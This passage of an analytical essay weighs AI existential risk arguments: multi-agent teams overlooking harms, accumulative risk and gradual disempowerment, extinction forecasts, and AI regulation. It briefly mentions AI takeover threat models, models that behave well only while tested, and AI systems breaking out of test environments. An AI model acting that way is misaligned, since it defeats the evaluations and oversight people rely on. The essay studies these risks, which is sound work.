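The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did, a detection rate 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

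On a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency, known from studies of bystanders, to assume that someone else will help. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, and when they did notice missed cases, they were less likely to fix the problem. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage across all five models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This analysis cannot prove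 what caused the gap, and the link was much weaker on the news task.

The remedies are better evidence because the researchers introduced them deliberately. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, it brought the teams' results back into the single agent's range. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

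*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. In its 77 scenarios, people share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The paper compares a single agent that serves everyone, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can communicate. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

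| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honored a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' agents often placed an order before reading the message containing the request. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

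The coordinator had an advantage because it saw everyone's requests, but that doesn't fully explain the results. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient whose facts came in over several calls, some agent ended up with all the facts.

Simple changes helped a lot here too. Better booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' average success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But each setting needed its own fix, and a team lead isn't always available when agents belonging to strangers interact.

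A supporter of case-by-case assessment can respond to both studies by assessing the whole team of agents as one case. This works if one company builds the team, but it is much harder if the agents belong to different people, because nobody oversees the combination or can test it beforehand. Neither study provides much evidence about extinction, since the harms were missed diagnoses in a test file, wasted computing time and spoiled dinner orders.

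### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin, from accumulative risk, in which many less severe disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord had defined an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", which seems to exclude accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission does little but the total can do permanent damage.

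She illustrates it with a story set in a highly automated future:

1. Fake videos and personalized propaganda make it hard to know what is true. Criminals use AI to break into household devices, and governments use it to watch their citizens.
2. People lose trust in the media and public institutions. Automated trading makes financial markets less stable.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
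4. Markets crash and riots begin. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and failures of AI systems spread to healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

The early steps could raise existential risk even though none is an existential threat by itself. Suppose the chance of the cyberattack is 1% a year. If a healthy society would fail to recover from it one time in 1,000, the yearly risk of permanent collapse is 0.001%. If years of distrust and instability raise that figure to one time in 20, the yearly risk rises to 0.05%, fifty times as high. No test of the attacking system would reveal this increase, because it comes from society's weaker ability to recover.

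The story is weaker at the end. The catastrophe still depends on one enormous event, a blackout across three continents, which would be worth preventing whatever the state of society. The final step also needs its own argument, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and economic crashes.

Kasirzadeh replies that past civilizations were less connected than today's. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy recovered.

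A large number of harms need not add up to extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring. Even many more unfair hiring decisions would not cause extinction unless something connected them to a much larger failure. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. According to research they cite, an irrecoverable collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely.

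Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that AI would cause human extinction has to explain why none of them could survive and adapt.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In her account, for example, citizens resist surveillance and governments react with more of it. Jedlička thinks people are at least as likely to respond to harms by organizing, changing the law or refusing to use the technology. Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries, though she expects society to become more fragile overall. She also acknowledges that researchers still need to find where the critical thresholds lie, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

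### Gradual disempowerment

In Kasirzadeh's story, AI systems do plenty of obvious harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Unlike the argument about a single power-seeking agent, theirs doesn't require any AI to seek power. It has six steps:

1. The economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
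2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work.
3. If AI takes over that work, people will have less influence of either kind.
4. Where these institutions already reward harmful behavior, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution can spread to the others. For example, a rich industry can buy political influence and use it to become richer.
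6. If all these institutions drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might eventually struggle even to survive.

The second step is the most original. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil-rich states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

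Suppose 10,000 firms each replace their accountants with an AI system that keeps honest books and never breaks a rule. The accountants would still lose their wages and their power to strike, and the government would lose the income tax they paid. If the same happened in almost every occupation, the effect would be enormous, but inspecting the systems one by one would not reveal the problem.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so even necessities become unaffordable. Even relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

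Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions over to AI does not by itself disempower anyone if people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it. Under their test, anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent has to show that people have lost those options for good.

### Could people stop a gradual loss?

One objection is that people would keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI and pay the workers it displaces. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may work less when the state takes more of their pay.

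Kulveit and colleagues expect redistribution to move the problem from the economy into politics. People who live on government payments would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They could still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to write and interpret the laws, and a state with automated police would have less to fear from protests. This argument shows that redistribution would make people more politically vulnerable, but not that voters would lose their influence. Retired people also depend on state payments, and politicians in many democracies work hard to please them.

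*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that a slow process leaves time to respond. It may be too late to stop a sudden AI takeover by the time it becomes obvious, but gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and people could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. The essay concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

This argument is persuasive if people notice the loss while they can still reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because rapid growth could hide people's declining influence, and companies that profited from automation would spend money to oppose restrictions. The hope that AI will help also depends on that AI being trustworthy.

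Others argue that even a tiny share of a vastly richer economy would keep everyone comfortable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that growth makes it cheap to satisfy people, but argues that they would still need land, food and energy. An AI able to outbid them for these would leave them worse off if bargaining broke down. Institutions could protect people by ensuring that the AI would lose from conflict, but only while that loss remained large compared with what the AI could produce. The argument applies to an AI that no longer needs people and has its own interests. If the AI instead faithfully serves its owners, the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

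Jedlička criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to enter. Jedlička expects major social conflict before AI replaces most human work, perhaps because people will expect to be replaced and act on that belief. Similarly, customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Social conflict might stop a gradual loss of control, but it could also be dangerous. His objection therefore makes the predicted path seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

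### Acting on shared causes

None of these objections makes product inspections a good defense against gradual disempowerment. Chin concludes that much of the work has to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people's economic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into measuring how much influence people have lost. Officials could track, for example, the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that comes from them.

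Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies to monitor AI's effects on different parts of society. They would share data and watch for risks that build up across sectors, much as financial regulators do. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI. This would combine assessing systems case by case with assessing AI as a whole, but it would require early-warning signs that nobody has yet identified.

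Regulators can deal directly with many common causes. They can require the developer of a widely used model to repair a flaw for all its customers, or forbid a power company to run its main and backup controls on the same model. Neither rule requires anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction.

Competitive pressure is harder to remove than a flaw that many systems share. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. A national law can bind all the companies in one country but not their foreign competitors, which is one reason some people want an international agreement to slow the race between developers.

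## Whether one probability of extinction can guide decisions

An international agreement to slow the race would be expensive, so governments would want to know how likely the race is to end in disaster. People often answer with a single percentage, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

A probability of extinction from AI expresses a degree of belief, since nobody can rerun the same decade a hundred times and count the extinctions. Someone who says 10% expects extinction about as strongly as they would expect to draw the black ball blindly from a bag of nine white balls and one black ball. A usable estimate also needs to specify an outcome, a deadline and an assumption about what people will do in the meantime.

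An estimate of extinction risk depends on what people are expected to do about the danger, which is easy to overlook. A reader commenting under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. Scientists can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody responds. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger, and the companies that build AI also try to make it controllable as part of making a good product. Forecasters can state which policies their estimates assume, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here, but a percentage alone doesn't include those assumptions.

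### How the best choice depends on the number

To choose between options by expected value, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose a government is considering a long halt to the training of stronger AI. It thinks the halt would cut the risk of extinction in half but would also delay new medicines, causing 40 million deaths. If *p* is the probability of extinction without a halt, and only the 8 billion people now alive count, the halt saves an expected *p* × 0.5 × 8 billion lives.

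| Probability of extinction without a halt | Expected lives saved by the halt | Lives lost to the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 40 million | No halt |
| 1% | 40 million | 40 million | Tie |
| 10% | 400 million | 40 million | Halt |

The answer also depends on whether the government counts people who might live in the future. If it counts a trillion of them, the halt saves an expected 50 million lives even when the probability of extinction is 0.01%. If there are enough future people, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because eternity is at stake.

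The case for halting AI development also depends on a guess that the halt would reduce existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting development would probably increase it, partly because society would then depend on a few companies and models. If they are right, a higher estimate of the danger is a stronger reason to reject the halt.

### Past cases, models and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to putting probabilities on unique events in general. They object to governments acting on this one, for the following reasons:

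1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts.
3. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of it.
5. A good record on other subjects does not show skill at this one.
6. Therefore governments should not restrict AI on the strength of such a probability.

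The opening premise applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these forecasts may help companies, so Anthropic could reasonably consider Hubinger's estimate when it decides what to train. The premise is also stricter than ordinary practice, since governments often have to act on disputed forecasts about wars and epidemics.

The claim about past cases is convincing. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

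The fourth premise is nearly as strong. Astronomers have a reliable model of asteroid risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which has the form of a model, but every number in it is a judgment.

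Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth premise with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

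This overstates the difficulty, because those totals come from scoring all the forecasts together. Checking only the lowest forecasts would require far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, probably none would happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be below 1%. But this check requires hundreds of similar questions with known answers, and human extinction can't provide any. A better argument for the premise is that skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Not many people would believe an excellent election forecaster who said that aliens will land next year.

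Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Another reader asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restrictions would probably make things worse. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a fair rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

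### Speculative risks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the matter. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly uncertain about how the future will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to settle that.

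Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero but research might settle it. By this definition, an impact by the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. In the best-known story about it, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They doubt that anyone would give such a system the chance. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

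That is a good answer to the fear of a machine that openly takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a machine that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. They may be right, but models in 2026 have become better at recognizing tests.

The asteroid YR4 shows that a speculative risk can deserve serious attention. Astronomers did not know whether the true risk was zero, but they had a sound model, and a 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to keep measuring. There is no such model for extinction from AI. The 2024 essay already made that objection, so calling the risk speculative adds no new reason to give it low priority.

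Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, offers a subtler reason for caution. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of being real. If research can settle the question, there is about a 90% chance that the answer will be reassuring. Worries that are easy to investigate therefore tend to fade, while the estimated probability of those that are hard to investigate stays near 10%. AI may have remained a worry partly because it is hard to analyze. That would not make 10% the wrong estimate today, but the worry's persistence is poor evidence for it.

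### The AI Futures Project's replies

The AI Futures Project accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers the difference a matter of degree. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. There has been one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but nobody would rely on that rate after a president had announced on television that he was starting another. Someone who knew the future completely would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe a probability of either 0% or 100%.

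The project is mostly right. *Risk and uncertainty* likewise argues that the basis for a probability can be anything from extremely weak to extremely good, with no sharp line between known and unknown probabilities. The one remaining difference between the risks of nuclear war and misalignment is what research could achieve. Nuclear weapons exist and a country has used them, so hardly any discovery could reduce the risk of nuclear war to zero, whereas a discovery about how AI systems form goals might do that for misalignment. This is a reason to pay for the research, but we cannot infer from it how worried to be before the results arrive.

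According to the project, setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the distinction were sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes quickly and that the worst scenarios depended on several unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily in other countries. The growthers were right, and the base-raters, according to the project, had mistakenly treated great uncertainty about a danger as confidence in safety.

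COVID-19 is a convincing example of the harm of waiting for proof. But the analogy makes the aggregate framing look stronger than it is, because the growthers had case counts and a simple model. If 100 cases double every five days, there will be 6,400 after a month. Nobody has a comparable count of AI systems on the way to seizing power. The project also acknowledges that it picked a case in which the worried side was right, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one in which the worried side was wrong. It replies that it asks only for ordinary judgment under uncertainty, weighing drawbacks against benefits.

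The reply only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research on AI risks and prepare for shocks. But they also want governments to reject restrictions on development, which is a bet that the danger is small or that restrictions would not reduce it. Advocates of a halt are also making a bet, which in the earlier example puts other people's access to medicines at risk.

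Some policies make sense whichever of these bets is right. Suppose a law requiring companies to report accidents had drawbacks as bad as losing 40,000 lives but reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would save an expected 80,000 lives if the risk were 0.01% and 80 million if it were 10%, so it would be worth passing at either estimate. Even with no risk of extinction, it might be worth passing if the reports also helped prevent ordinary accidents. Both sides support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more openness from developers. The exact probability matters most for expensive measures such as a halt.

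### What experts believe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard before it began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 LLMs from 33 developers.

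| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread or mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter at or above 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Much the same | Between 40% and 60% | Mean 50.5% |
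| 241 LLMs | Same as the researchers | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

Much of the variation comes from who was surveyed. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The Harvard question was also worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number. Individual experts differ even more. Grey and Segerie list estimates from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

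The estimates also cover different periods, which affects how they compare. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% risk is about 1% a year. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, so Hubinger's yearly risk is more than 25 times as high.

The tournament is the most discouraging result for anyone who wants a single probability of extinction. The participants knew the subject, had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. If the halt in the earlier example halved the risk for the rest of the century, it would be justified at the AI experts' median estimate but not at the superforecasters'.

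The LLMs' estimates are much closer together than the people's, but this is little evidence that they are accurate. Models from different companies are trained on overlapping text, so they may be repeating the same published estimates.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about each of 24 AI risks separately. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the most severe risks for the next five years.

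The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as before. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competition. With practical safety measures in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

A catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), so these percentages are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Nobody can combine them into a total, because the categories overlap. Eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but an AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon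 could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The study is more useful for setting priorities than for measuring the overall danger, because it gives estimates with and without safety measures, and governments need to compare the two. Competition, for example, was one of the two most severe risks under business as usual, but was not among the five that stayed above 10% with safety measures in place. The experts apparently think that people can do something about competition. No test of a single system would measure this risk, so AI danger can be divided into parts without dividing it by product.

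### Why good forecasts of progress are not enough

Forecasters can at least check their predictions about what AI will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these predictions and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

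Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI's future, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

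This record weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They reasoned that training in forecasting usually beats expertise in a field, but the AI experts have predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters have.

It does not follow that the experts are right about extinction. If a catastrophe requires AI to reach some level of ability, its probability has two factors:

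P(catastrophe) = P(ability) × P(catastrophe if AI has that ability)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 4% chance of extinction if it does. Multiplying them gives 0.4%, about the same as the superforecasters' median. If Todd's evidence persuades the forecaster to raise the chance of arrival to 80%, the result is 3.2%, close to the AI experts' median. The 4% is still a guess, because it depends on what the systems would try to do, how well people would defend themselves and whether anyone could recover, and benchmarks don't measure those things. Faster progress might also raise the 4% by leaving less time to prepare, or lower it by giving defenders better tools.

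AI may eventually make better forecasts of this kind than people do. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI forecasters of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. A conditional question asks, for instance, how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins.

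Governments need to estimate what a policy would cause, which is even harder. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory would not show that its policies did the damage. Likewise, governments might halt AI development only after a terrifying accident. Extinction could then be more likely in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one, even if the halt reduced the danger. Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with a strategy game because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with the real world.

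Alexander adds that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Their skill at forecasting politics did not carry over even to AI progress, a related subject with clear answers, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts.

### Estimates for particular systems and pathways

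Some of the missing evidence exists for individual systems. For example, the UK AI Security Institute measured a 60% attack rate for Mythos 5 from repeated cases, much as an insurer estimates risk. The rate may not hold in other settings, but another laboratory can repeat the test to check.

Estimates for a pathway to disaster usually have much better evidence behind the early steps than the later ones. For a biological attack, researchers could measure how much a model helps people with little training, and past outbreaks show how diseases spread, but there are no cases of a disease killing everyone. Researchers also now have records of the early steps of an AI takeover, such as breaking out of a test environment, but not of the later ones. Multiplying a measured probability of 60% by several guesses still produces a guess. Adding up the probabilities of known pathways also leaves out any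 pathways that nobody has thought of.

Separating the steps reveals uncertainty that isn't visible in a single number. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose ten accounts of AI's future seem equally plausible, and the risk is 0.1% in nine of them and 50% in the tenth. The average is about 5%, although the risk isn't close to 5% in any of them. Bates's own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

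A government that had to decide today on expected value should use the 5% average in this example, because the tenth account might be correct. But if it could wait, it would gain more from finding out whether that account is correct than from asking another thousand people for a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, because people can check them. Such forecasts need careful definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

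How good an estimate has to be depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to give an agent internet access can use a measured attack rate and does not need to estimate the risk of extinction. A government considering a halt to all frontier training has no equivalent measurement, so whether it acts or waits, it will rely on judgment about systems that do not exist yet.

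## What each framing does to public attention and to law

Governments have limited time to spend on judging AI systems that nobody has built yet. Critics of the extinction warnings argue that this time is taken away from helping people whom existing AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

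### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues call this complaint the distraction argument and reconstruct it as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet.
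2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure, but the recent release of ChatGPT is enough to explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, and they did so while playing down the dangers of their industries. As for steering discussion toward the future, Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline, probably because present harms damage a brand. Politicians have also addressed present harms. President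 Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes.

The point about causes is convincing. The evidence about politicians is weaker, because it shows that they still give present harms some attention, but not that they give them as much as they would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so evidence from people without that connection is useful.

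*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, says the experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms such as discrimination, and others read about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading those headlines, participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

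Samples of this size are unlikely to miss a large effect. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, for example, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift in opinion. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect opinion differently.

Lawmakers' time is also limited in a way that worry is not. A participant can give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but a committee that spends six of its twelve days of hearings on extinction has only six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself made a modest claim, telling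 the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Talk of extinction may have the opposite problem of not holding people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how the story involves them. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's post shows that an extinction warning can reach an enormous audience, but its 150 million views don't show that anyone acted on it.

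The promise of powerful AI may distract politicians more than the danger does. Tech Policy Press argues that leaders who face problems with no quick solution are eager to believe companies that promise AGI, and that the public suffers when they do. Leaders could make this mistake even if they had never heard of existential risk.

### Rules on uses

The distraction argument therefore does not hold for ordinary readers and remains unproven for lawmakers. Their laws show more directly which dangers they have dealt with.

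Many older laws regulate a product according to its use, whether or not it contains AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, according to their intended use and how badly a failure could hurt a patient. An app that counts steps needs no review, but a program that looks for strokes in brain scans does. Its maker has to provide evidence for that use, often by comparing the program with a similar product already on sale. Selling it for another disease can require a new application. Because developers keep retraining AI, the FDA also lets a maker submit a plan for future updates and then carry them out without applying each time.

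This is pure case-by-case assessment, but it protects patients only from products that go through it. Epic's sepsis tool, which did badly in the Michigan tests, reached doctors without an FDA review. In 2024 the agency reviewed and authorized another company's sepsis software.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the idea to many parts of the economy. It bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing, border control and running critical infrastructure. AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. A chatbot might therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank applicants, but not when the employer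 uses it to write event invitations. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, provides a theory for this approach in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He argues that "AI" is not a useful name for something to govern, because it refers to a worldwide ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software, not to a new technology with governance problems of its own. If so, a general law on AI would have to cover most of computing or choose arbitrarily which parts to cover. Sector-specific laws avoid this problem. Copyright law can deal with the books companies copy for training, and medical regulators can deal with diagnostic software.

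In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller addresses the extinction warnings. The paper's subtitle calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists often misjudge the social and political effects of technology because they concentrate on how it works. In four decades of studying those effects, he had never before seen people treat a technology as a harbinger of doom.

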